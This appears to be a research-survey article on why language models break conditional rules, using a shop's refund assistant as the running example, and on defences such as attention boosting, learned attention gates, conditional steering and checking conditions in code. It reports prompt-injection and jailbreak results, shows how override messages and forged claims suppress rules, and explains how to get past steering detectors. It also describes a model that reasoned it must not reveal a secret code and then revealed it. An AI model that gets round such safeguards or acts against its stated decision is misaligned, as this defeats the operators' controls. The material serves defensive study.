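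| Customer's note | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek with reasoning | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Haiku with reasoning | Seed-2.0-Mini | Seed with reasoning | GPT-6.1-Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (% approved) | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Made-up fact | +19.8 | +0.6 | +8.9 | +4.0 | +22.1 | +28.2 | 0.0 |
| Argument | −6.9 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
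| Emotional appeal | −0.8 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Insults and threats | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −4.1 | 0.0 |
| Forged approval | −6.7 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +32.6 | 0.0 |

Pleading, arguing and threatening hardly helped. A made-up fact that supplied what the request lacked often did, which suggests that these models mostly applied their criteria but didn't always distinguish the customer's claims from the records. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests under any tactic, but it had helped select them, since the researchers kept only requests that it and another model had both labelled as clear denials.

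The same claim usually worked better in a separate message than in the original request. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning approved 3.0% of requests when the claim came with the request, but 22.4% when it followed a denial. Merely asking again after a denial almost never worked. In a stricter comparison, the researchers put only the word "Noted" between the request and the claim, so the model had no earlier decision to revise. The claim still worked better in a separate message in six of seven settings, and four of those six differences appeared again in a replication.

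One explanation is that a later message looks newer than the fact sheet. When Yao and colleagues added a line saying that someone had rechecked the records and found them unchanged, the gap remained significant only for Seed with reasoning. But the line also reduced approvals of fresh requests, so it did more than show which information was newer. A system-prompt instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified cut approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families that had a gap, but it helped Seed much less.

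Agents that can look up the truth also sometimes accept false claims. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an airline agent whose database listed a passenger as a regular member. A Mistral model accepted the passenger's false claim of Gold status in two of four trials and offered compensation, while GPT-5 offered none in any trial. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested older models in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They found that adversaries who took a service agent's policy into account got it to break that policy more often than those who relied on generic pressure.

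In all these tests, the model had a record that contradicted or failed to support the claim, so believing the customer was a mistake. Under the record rule, an assistant without a login result has no such record to check.

### How text competes for attention

Lost facts and weakened rules can result from how attention heads divide their attention. An item's share is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all items, according to the formula given for filter heads.

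Suppose an attention head gives the refund rule a score of 2 and three other items a score of 0, counting each piece of text as one item. The rule's share is e² / (e² + 3) = 7.39 / 10.39, or 0.71. Now a message adds one item with a score of 3. The rule's share falls to 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 + 20.09), or 0.24, and the new item's share is 0.66. The rule's score hasn't changed and the head can still read the rule, but it now copies mostly from the new item.

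The competing text doesn't need a high score if there is enough of it. Increasing the number of items scored 0 from 3 to 23 also lowers the rule's share to 0.24. The rule would need a score of about 4 to regain a share of 0.71 against the item scored 3. Attention boosting works by raising an instruction's score. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) derives theoretical guarantees for this method.

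The effect on the answer, though, depends on what the head copies as well as where it copies from, and on all the other heads, so a head's share of attention doesn't directly measure influence. Xiang (2026) found in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to how much of a prompt's influence survives.

### Facts the model no longer uses

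Suppose an account passed from Ana to Ben in March, and Ana asks for the record in May. The account's history names both of them. If the assistant relies on the earlier entry, it will treat the condition as met even though nobody has lied.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied this kind of error by giving models several values for the same variable, one after another, and asking for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered correctly when the value had never changed, even in prompts of the same length. When the value changed repeatedly, the model gave 333 wrong answers in the simplest test, and 331 of them were outdated values of the right variable.

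When Qwen answered with an outdated preference in a set of test conversations, the current preference was still present inside the model. A probe at the point of answering gave it an average probability of about 85%, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But Qwen's attention favoured outdated values more strongly when it was wrong. A test of whether attention caused the errors used Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that makes the same mistake. Disabling attention heads that promoted outdated values corrected 38.4% of its errors, while disabling random heads in the same layers corrected 8.7%.

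The current value can get a smaller share than the outdated values combined, even if it has the highest score. If it scores 2 and three outdated values score 1.5 each, its share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 4.48), or 0.35, and theirs is 0.65. The wording and placement of old information also affect the answer. Moving a mention of an old value closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the text clearly described that value as historical. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case.

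Newer models handle simple updates well. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly in a test with 256 outdated values, but the strongest models tested still struggled with complicated histories. Given warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state directly. An order history is much simpler than these logs, but the result is a reason to have the shop's software work out the current account holder rather than the model.

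Unrelated text can also make a model miss a fact. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, by placing short unsafe passages in neutral text and increasing the total length from 256 words to about 32,000. The share of unsafe texts that the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage instead, detection fell by only 18 points, so diluting the passage reduced detection more than the added length did.

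In the six guard models examined more closely, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a fifth and a third of its earlier level. Increasing the most relevant heads' attention to the passage recovered at most 6.4 points of detection, while removing the surrounding text recovered 22.5 points. Reduced attention in those heads therefore explains only part of the failure.

### A theory of how text can suppress a rule

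Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Logicbreaks*, developed a mathematical account of how added text can stop a model from following a rule in its prompt. They write rules as Horn clauses, which have the form "if P and Q, then R". The shop could use three of them:

- If the order is under 30 days old (A), it is within the refund window (B).
- If the customer has a receipt (C), the purchase is proven (D).
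- If the order is within the window (B) and the purchase is proven (D), a refund is allowed (E).

The standard way to work out what follows is forward chaining. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. For a customer with a recent order and a receipt, this gives

{A, C} → {A, B, C, D} → {A, B, C, D, E}

If the order is old, the process starts from {C}, reaches {C, D} and stops without allowing a refund.

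Xue and colleagues define correct rule-following by three properties. A sequence of steps is monotone if no fact disappears from one step to the next, maximal if every rule whose conditions hold takes effect, and sound if a rule justifies every new fact. They prove that a sequence has all three properties exactly when forward chaining produces it. An adversary can therefore make the model drop a fact, skip a rule that applies, or add a fact that no rule supports.

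The wording of the shop's policy determines which of these failures produce a false permit. Under the three clauses above, the model must derive permission for a refund, so forgetting the receipt or ignoring a rule leads only to a false refusal. The model would have to draw an unsupported conclusion to give an improper refund. The policy could instead say "if the order is 30 days old or more, decline", with the assistant otherwise doing what customers ask. Forgetting the order's age or ignoring the rule would then be enough to produce an improper refund. This is a reason to write safety rules that state when an action is permitted rather than when it is forbidden, although it helps only if the model declines by default.

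Xue and colleagues also prove that a transformer with only one layer and one attention head can do one step of forward chaining, if the prompt is not too long. The head finds the rules whose conditions hold and adds up their conclusions. The feed-forward block then rounds each total to 0 or 1, and the model repeats the process for the next step. A model that must answer in a single pass can't reuse a layer this way. If each layer can look up only one step, as *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) assumes, a longer chain of rules needs more layers.

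The weakness is that the model adds contributions instead of combining them with a logical "or". With an "or", once one rule has produced "decline", the result is 1 whatever the other items contribute. A sum gives the same result in ordinary cases. If two rules both produce "decline", the total is 2, which the feed-forward block rounds to 1. But if some other text contributes −2, the total is 0 and "decline" disappears, even though both rules apply and the model has evaluated their conditions correctly.

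Xue and colleagues prove that interfering inputs exist for each of the three properties. But the proof lets the adversary insert any numbers, including negative ones, which is closer to activation steering than to typing text. They assume that some real words could act as negative numbers.

### Evidence that text weakens rules

To test the theory on text, Xue and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on crafting recipes from the game Minecraft. They then ran an automated search for added text that would make the model ignore one recipe, and whatever depended on it, while getting the rest right. This worked in 29% of cases when the problems needed at most one step, 23% with up to three steps and 11% with up to five. The rates rose to 46%, 33% and 21% when counting any response that left out the targeted steps, even if the rest was wrong.

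When the attacks succeeded, the models' attention to the suppressed rule dropped sharply. In the one-step problems, attention to it in layers 6 to 8 fell from 0.91–0.95 to 0.25–0.32. In problems with up to five steps, it fell from 0.78–0.97 to 0.07 or 0.08. The researchers also tried 15 handwritten prompts on Llama-3-8B, with rules such as giving a fixed reply to any question about sweet potatoes. A generic message to disregard the model's instructions lowered attention to the rule in most layers, including a drop from 0.98 to 0.44 in layer 16.

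These drops fit the theory, but they don't show that lost attention caused the failures. A model that stops following a rule for some other reason might also stop attending to it. Xue and colleagues describe the connection between their theory and large models as "only correlational". Both models are also far behind current ones.

A more direct test uses Qwen-VL, a model that reads images. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that certain altered images made the model violate its safety instructions 88% of the time. Increasing its attention to the system prompt cut that to 26% with the same images. Attention to the rule therefore affects whether the model follows it. But a large enough increase in attention could counteract an attack that works in some other way, so the result doesn't prove that the images succeeded only by drawing attention away from the rule. It also doesn't show that text has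 the same effect.

Rules can also weaken without an adversary. Xiang gave small models pairs of different prompts followed by the same text and measured how much the models' internal states still differed. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as the length of the text to the power of −0.55 to −0.7. At an exponent of −0.6, ten times as much text would leave about a quarter of the difference. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction made it follow the instruction more in conversations, but also made it more likely to echo the instruction.

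This decay probably overstates the problem for a refund rule in a real conversation. Xiang kept the later text identical, whereas an assistant's refusal to give a refund stays in the conversation, where it can affect later steps. But a prompt can be easy to detect inside a model without having much effect. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They could identify the type of system prompt at every layer, but the prompt substantially changed the computation in only a few layers. Safety prompts had particularly shallow effects.

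### Replacing the rule

Whether a message announcing a new refund policy overrides the old rule depends on how much authority the model gives each, as well as how much attention. Some models favour the user over the system prompt, as the conflicts between formatting instructions showed. Models trained to respect the instruction hierarchy should reject the new policy because it comes from the wrong source, but only if they keep track of where each piece of text came from.

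Chat software marks the source of every message with tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to read which source a model attributes text to. They trained the probes on identical passages in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tagged real user messages as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from a user. The models were apparently relying more on how the text sounded than on its tag.

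In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes detected the least of this confusion to 70% where they detected the most. Text further into the prompt also registered less as system text, even inside system tags, so a refund rule at the end of a very long system prompt might carry less authority than one at the start.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which an attempt to replace a model's instructions takes hold. Their main test used a company's support assistant instructed to decline questions unrelated to the company's products. Some messages tried to override those instructions, and the researchers recorded the model's activations when these attempts succeeded and when they failed. They then copied the average activation from the failed attempts into the successful ones,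 at the last token of the prompt.

In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an attack in a message from the first of the model's 36 layers. Patching had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 92% of cases. Patching also worked best at late layers in the other models. This resembles the gap between detecting harm and refusing, since the model represents the attack many layers before patching can change whether it resists.

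Layer 24 meets some of the criteria for a gate. It is localized, and a patch taken from direct attacks also worked against disguised ones. But the effect was mostly one-way. On prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed, copying in the average resisting state raised resistance from 57% to 93%, while copying in the average obeying state left it at 54%. A two-way switch should have lowered it. Wen and colleagues also found that neither the attention heads nor the feed-forward block in layer 24 produced most of the effect. The signal was already in the residual stream before layer 24.

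Patching was much less effective on more varied attacks. On two public collections with more natural phrasing, it changed only about 12% of responses at the most effective layer. The effect was also weaker in reasoning models, and no single patch controlled what agents did over several steps.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

Another way to find the failure is to examine the model's written reasoning, which *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* uses to sort violations by the first step that went wrong. In an identification failure, the model overlooks or misstates the relevant instruction. In a conflict resolution failure, it notices the instructions but ranks them incorrectly. In a realization failure, it reaches the right decision but writes a response that contradicts it. The researchers put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between conflicting system and user instructions, then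 had another model classify each failure from the written reasoning.

For rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at conflict resolution when the instructions were close together. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to identify the system's instruction. Gemma-4-31B broke fewer rules but shifted in the same direction. An unusually long conversation could therefore weaken the refund rule in these models even if the customer never mentions the rule.

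The pattern was different for safety rules, such as keeping a code secret. Gemma rarely broke them at any length. Qwen usually identified the rule but resolved the conflict incorrectly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realization. One model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a code, then revealed it while describing its instructions in another form. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of what a model computes, but failures like this show that a model can write down the correct decision and still not follow it.

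In a separate test, Gemma recognized a conflict between instructions but often failed to follow the higher-ranking one. The system prompt told the model to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. With one exchange in between, the model kept to English in 61.7% of cases, and with eight it never did. When asked whether the user's request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length.

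## Strengthening a condition inside the model

White-box access lets a developer reinforce a rule as well as break one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can raise the rule's share of attention, reduce the influence of less trusted text, add a switch the model lacks, or retrain the model to act more reliably on what it detects. A shop that rents a model usually can't do any of this and has to rely on its prompt and the provider's training.

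### Raising the rule's share of attention

Attention boosting adds a constant B to the attention score of every token in an instruction. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* does this in every head and layer. Attention weights are proportional to e^(score), so adding B multiplies the instruction's weight by e^B before the head rescales all the weights to sum to one.

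In the earlier example, a message with a score of 3 cut the refund rule's share from 0.71 to 0.24. Raising the rule's score from 2 to 4 almost undoes this:

share of the rule = e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3 + e³) = 54.6 / 77.7 = 0.70

The message's share falls from 0.66 to 0.26, and the combined share of the three other items falls from 0.10 to 0.04. If one of those items is the order's date, the head now copies mostly from the rule and hardly at all from the date the rule depends on.

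The method builds on Xue and colleagues' theory of rule suppression. If m instruction rules and k competing ones apply, boosting multiplies the strength that interfering text needs to cancel a rule by about

(m e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one rule, three competitors and B = 2, this is 10.39 / 4, or 2.6. Boosting therefore makes the rule harder, but not impossible, to cancel. In a small model trained on logic problems, a larger B meant the interfering text had to appear more times before the model dropped a fact or skipped a rule. Accuracy without interference fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5.

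In Llama-3-8B, boosting an instruction raised average success from 86.0% to 92.5% at adopting a persona and from 69.3% to 88.0% at expressing an emotion. Average success stayed at 62.5% on factual questions and changed little on avoiding toxic text. The jailbreak scores are hard to interpret because adding a random vector to the activations produced a score of 82.5%, well above the 59.4% from boosting.

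Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the request. SpotLight, another method, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention and scored higher on emotions, at 92.7%. But at a strong setting, a model told to sound sad and asked to define art wrote only about its sadness. A refund assistant with this fault might recite the policy without checking the order. Boosting by a constant caused only small losses of fluency and relevance. But it still strengthens the instruction on every request, and *The Safety Operator* (2026) objects that such methods can't weaken a safety rule when it causes false refusals.

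### Learned gates for untrusted text

The opposite approach is to reduce attention to text that might carry an attack. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. By default, the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output are trusted, and tool outputs are not. Each attention head then gets a number g for every pairing of the label it is writing at with the label it is reading from, and the score changes to

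new score = old score + log σ(g)

Here σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Since e^(log σ(g)) is σ(g), adding log σ(g) multiplies the token's weight by σ(g) before rescaling. If the message with a score of 3 is a retrieved email and σ(g) is 0.1, the email's weight drops from 20.1 to 2.0, and the unboosted rule's share rises from 0.24 to 0.60.

Training sets each head's gates separately, using examples in which the preferred answer follows the user and the rejected answer follows an instruction planted in the data. A head that passes on instructions can stop attending to the email while another head still attends to it, so the model can still summarize it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains 46,080 parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, while SecAlign, a leading defence that fine-tunes the model on similar examples, trains 349 million.

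The table compares the two defences. The attack rates are for the most successful of several attackers. Each attacker was a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write planted instructions, and it saw only its target's replies. The exam prompts included five worked examples. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of tasks for agents.

| Measure (%) | No defence | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
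| GPT-OSS-20B: attacks that succeeded | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: attacks that succeeded | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B: exam questions answered correctly | 68.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: exam questions answered correctly | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDojo tasks completed | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: AgentDyn tasks completed | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |

The attack rates probably make the gates look somewhat stronger than they are. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 3% of the time, while the one trained against SecAlign succeeded against the same gated model 10% of the time. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker rarely succeeded in training and so had little to learn from. They also used 50 rounds of automated research to develop a white-box attack specifically against the gates. It succeeded 50% of the time,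 but needed roughly three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

On AgentDyn, Llama completed just over half as many tasks with the gates as without them, possibly because some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it retrieves, which this defence treats as data. The gates also made GPT-OSS-20B worse at reporting attacks. When asked to summarize emails and flag planted instructions, it flagged 3.1% of them with the gates and 11.0% without them.

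The gates work better when each head has its own setting. With untrusted text turned down equally in every head, GPT-OSS-20B completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, but 11.1% of attacks succeeded. With learned gates, it completed 59.6% of tasks and only 1.1% of attacks succeeded. A stronger uniform cut stopped almost all the attacks, but the model completed only 22.6% of the tasks. These results suggest that no single setting for the whole model lets it read a text without also obeying it.

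For the refund assistant, the default labels would trust the wrong source. The customer's claim about the date arrives in a trusted message, while the order record comes from a tool and counts as untrusted. The shop would have to swap these labels. Shilov and colleagues' method allows this but doesn't determine which sources deserve trust.

### Switches that engineers add

*PatchBench* (2026) found that adding a refusal vector to every request produced high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worse answers to benign ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add the missing "if". They compute a condition vector c from prompts that do and don't belong to some category, and a refusal vector v from refusing and complying replies. While the model runs, they measure how closely its activation h lines up with c, which, leaving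 out a small adjustment, is

s = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

If s passes a threshold θ, the method adds αv to the activation, as in ordinary steering. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether s must be above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the method adds the refusal vector when s at layer 7 is below 0.048.

With this switch, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, but only 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Results were similar in a small Qwen model and in OLMo. Several conditions can share the refusal vector, so a developer can write "refuse if the request is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". A developer can also have the model refuse everything outside one category. This worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, which are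 harder to tell apart from other requests.

All these conditions are topics. A refund switch would need a vector that separates 29-day-old orders from 31-day-old ones, even though the topic of the requests is the same. The direction that Thavarasa and Sukumar fitted to the truth value of "greater than 5" is a natural starting point, but nobody has tried to build a switch from it.

Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, comes closer to a condition about the case at hand. One rule is meant to make Mistral 7B decline a question if the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, much as a shop might decline a refund if the file contains no receipt. A vector p detects the condition, and the added circuit outputs a steering vector q when p · h exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. With 100 training examples, accuracy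 rose from 61.8% to 79.6%, and general conversation scores didn't fall.

Keeping the two parts separate shows which one is failing. The chance of the desired behaviour is approximately

P(detector fires) × P(steering works when it fires) + P(detector misses and the model behaves correctly anyway)

Detection was harder than steering for missing information but easier for harmful requests. The method also works without a threshold. A variant that adds q in proportion to p · h did about as well as the thresholded version on missing information and better on harmful requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) likewise uses a learned transformation that produces almost no steering on benign prompts and a refusal vector on malicious ones.

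Once the switch is on, conditional steering still changes every number in the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two more filters. The first limits steering to the numbers that reliably differ between undesired and desired text. The second allows a number to be changed only if its current value is more typical of undesired text. The paper fixes the acceptable loss of fluency and exam performance in advance, then compares how far each method can reduce toxic text in Gemma-3-4B within those limits. Without steering, 6.52% of outputs were toxic. Scaling the steering by a probe's output cut this to 3.52%, and adding the filters cut it to 0.48%.

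The second filter assumes that undesired and desired text are equally common. Suppose a value is twice as likely in toxic text. Under that assumption, the probability that the text is toxic is 2/3, so the filter allows the steering. If only one text in 20 is toxic, the probability is (2 × 0.05) / (2 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 10%, and steering would usually be a mistake. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed frequency of undesired text when most requests are benign, but they didn't test this.

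### The detector becomes the target

The switch in conditional steering is a real gate. Engineers built it to be localized, causal and separable, and one refusal vector works with many conditions. Lee and colleagues flipped the gate by reversing the comparison between s and the threshold θ, which made the model refuse harmless prompts and comply with harmful ones. This requires white-box access, but a customer can look for wording that puts s on the wrong side of θ.

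As an invented example, suppose an assistant declines 80% of refunds on old orders by itself. An added detector catches 95% of old orders, and steering then produces a refusal 98% of the time. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the assistant's own mistakes, the overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 97%. An adversary who finds wording that the detector catches only 20% of the time lowers that rate to 84%, close to the original 80%.

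Even attacks that weren't designed for the detector can get past conditional steering. *HARC* tested Lee and colleagues' method against four standard jailbreaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate fell only from 43.0% to 35.5%, while refusals of harmless test requests rose from 10.9% to 28.3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 63.2% to 58.9%. These totals don't show whether the detector missed the disguised requests or the refusal vector was too weak to stop the answers. Kalajdzievski reports a better result, with accuracy rising from 61.7% to 85.0% on a test of harmful requests, but that test used one fixed phrase meant to start the reply with agreement. The training examples apparently contained the same phrase, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works against an adversary who changes it.

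### Training harm and refusal to move together

HARC starts from the finding that models represent harm and refusal separately. Jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B exploited this in different ways. Asking the model to play a character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewriting a request to sound innocent suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. In the first two cases, the harm signal came back strongly while the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late to stop it.

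The method therefore trains the model on both the request and the start of the response. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions. On a harmful request, training reduces the loss

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. On harmless requests, training pushes both signals to zero or below. Further terms train the model to write refusals of harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. No term in L links the two signals directly. They come to move together because training raises both on the same requests, and afterwards the two directions were more alike in the trained layers.

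Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Refusals on the test of harmless requests also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen, and average scores on general tasks hardly changed. Another training method, RepBend, did better on attacks alone, cutting their success rate to 1.9% in Qwen, but it made the model refuse every harmless request in that test.

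The method is weakest against the code disguise, which still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama, down from 35%. The model had shown almost no harm signal on these requests, so there was little for the training to strengthen. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the method. Someone able to retrain the model could also undo the method's effect with about 160 harmful examples.

A refund version would tie "order too old" to "decline". That might help an assistant that recognizes an old order and refunds it anyway, the kind of gap Mythos 5 showed between its answers and its actions. But it would tie the verdict to one kind of response, so the shop would have to retrain the model whenever it wanted a different one.

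Training a model to be steerable from the start may make the steering harder to undo with text. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a small model that learned during pretraining to steer its output towards a requested concept. The researchers ran an automated search for added text that would cancel the steering. The pretrained steering kept 88% to 92% of its strength, while steering by prompt in two ordinary models kept 19% to 26%. However, the steerable model was worse overall than those two, and writing about a requested concept is much simpler than following a rule with exceptions.

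### Changing what the heads copy

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, one for each position, weighted by the attention shares. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* rescales the value vectors and leaves the shares unchanged. By default, it multiplies the values for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the conflicting user instruction by 0.25. If the system's rule has a share of 0.24 and the user's message has 0.66, their effective weights become 0.84 and 0.165. The order's date keeps its original weight, whereas attention boosting would have reduced it.

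The edit applies only to heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the model's first predicted word. This could be a poor way to choose heads in a refund assistant whose replies all begin with "Thanks", whichever instruction it follows.

Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time when it disagreed with the user about things like the language of the answer. The edit raised this to between 70% and 92%, while adding a sentence to the system prompt to stress the rule never raised it above 32%. Gains were smaller on a broader test that included tool outputs and safety rules, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 11.4 to 38.3.

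The developer has to mark which passages conflict. Marking the whole system prompt and the whole user message is simpler, but it weakens the user's question along with the conflicting demand, and Llama's score on a general exam fell from 66.1 to 57.6. A milder setting kept the score at 64.2 and still raised compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the two instructions agreed, the edit should have had no effect. The average score fell by only 2 points, but scores on two of the safety tests fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

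The edit favours whichever text the developer marks. The researchers also reversed it, so that models gave less weight to a constraint from someone senior, such as a chief executive, than to a conflicting one from someone junior. Compliance with the senior person's constraint fell from 34–61% to 8–18%. A developer who marked the wrong text could therefore strengthen the customer's demand as much as the method is meant to strengthen the shop's rule.

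Editing values added about 1% to the time per word, while a method that rescales attention shares made the model 2.4 times slower. That slowdown depends on the implementation. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Nagendra Prasad et al., 2026) notes that adding a constant to the attention scores works with the fast routines that models normally use. Another attention method, in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), adds only about 0.03 seconds per request.

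### Comparing the methods

| Method | Failure it addresses | Tested against an adversary who adapts to it? | Cost on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention boosting | Other text weakens the rule | Not in the main experiments | Small losses of fluency and relevance; facts get less attention |
| Learned attention gates | Retrieved text replaces the rule | Yes, with and without white-box access | One or two points on exams; far fewer AgentDyn tasks completed |
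| Conditional activation steering | The model doesn't refuse a given category | No, and standard jailbreaks often got past it | Slightly more false refusals in its own tests, many more in a later test on Llama |
| Logical implication circuit | The model doesn't respond to a condition it can detect | No, only one fixed phrase | No clear loss in general conversation |
| GAPS filters | Conditional steering changes more than it needs to | No | Held within a preset limit |
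| HARC | The model detects harm but doesn't refuse | No | No clear loss on average |
| Editing values | The model ranks the user above the system | No, only fixed conflicts | About 2 points when instructions agree; up to 8.5 on an exam |

The learned gates faced much tougher attacks than the other methods, so comparing attack rates doesn't show which method works best. The methods also address different failures, so a developer might need more than one, but nobody has measured how they interact.

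None of these methods is designed to catch a customer who lies about the facts. If a customer says that a 45-day-old order is 12 days old and the assistant believes it, boosting the rule makes the assistant apply it more faithfully to the wrong date. A condition detector reads activations that the lie has already shaped. Learned gates train a model to read untrusted text without obeying it, but that doesn't address a false date, which isn't an instruction. HARC acknowledges the equivalent problem for harm, since its method has no signal to use when the model takes both the request and its own answer to be harmless. Weakening the customer's whole message would weaken the lie, but it would also weaken a truthful report that the date on file is wrong.

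Boosting might help indirectly when the shop has a reliable record. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified prevented many improper approvals, and boosting attention to that instruction might prevent more. Boosting wouldn't help with the record rule if the assistant has no login result to check.

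## Checking a safety condition outside the model

Whether a model should judge the condition in a conditional rule depends mostly on what evidence would settle it. A shop with a login system, for example, doesn't need the model to judge whether the user is the account holder. A developer would benefit from considering this before deciding how to make the model follow the rule.

### Sorting conditions by evidence

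Some conditions depend on facts stored in databases or login systems, such as an order's age. Others require a judgement about text, such as whether a message asks for medical advice. Still others depend on claims that nobody in the conversation can check, such as the user's stated reason for asking.

| Condition | What settles it | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The order is under 30 days old | The order record | Code |
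| The user is the account holder | A login | Code |
| The user's role covers this data | A table of permissions | The database |
| The customer has agreed to the booking | A confirmation button or the conversation | Code if there is a button, otherwise a model |
| The message asks for medical advice | The message itself | A model, with a separate checker if errors are costly |
| The user is a nurse | A professional register, if the company can consult it | Code, or nobody |
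| The user wants the information for research | Nothing available in the chat | Nobody |

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits an airline's customer-service policy into 43 requirements and labels each by the evidence needed to check it. Software could check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the details of the action alone. Another 10 also need a database lookup, for example to see whether the customer holds a basic economy ticket. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, such as whether the agent offered travel insurance. By this count, ordinary code with database access could check 24 of the 43 requirements (56%).

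A company can raise that share by changing how it collects the evidence. For example, it can have users click a button marked "confirm booking", which code can record, instead of typing a reply like "sure, sounds good", which a model has to interpret.

Some rules need to be split into parts that code can check and parts that it can't. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Code can check the first three conditions against records. Only the last depends on the customer's own account of events, so only those cases need a model or a member of staff.

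### Putting the condition in code

For the refund rule, the payment software would issue a refund only if

(the logged-in customer placed the order) and (today's date − order date < 30 days)

The assistant can still discuss the refund and request it, but its request has no effect if either part of the condition is false. A customer could persuade the assistant that a 45-day-old order is 12 days old and still not get the refund.

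This protection works only if the software looks up the order date itself instead of taking it from the assistant. Suppose the refund function accepts an order number and the order's age, and the assistant fills in "12" because the customer said so. The code will compare 12 with 30 and approve the refund, even if the order is older.

The record rule allows a stronger arrangement. After a customer logs in, the software can give the assistant only that customer's record. The assistant then has no other records to disclose, whatever a stranger makes it believe.

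In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had language models judge this sort of condition instead. They used two collections of database questions, Spider and the more complex BIRD, and gave each database four roles with different access to its tables and columns. The model had to write a database query if the user's role allowed it and refuse otherwise. They compared a model that decided and answered in one step, a pair of models in which one wrote the query and the other checked it against the policy, and models fine-tuned on examples.

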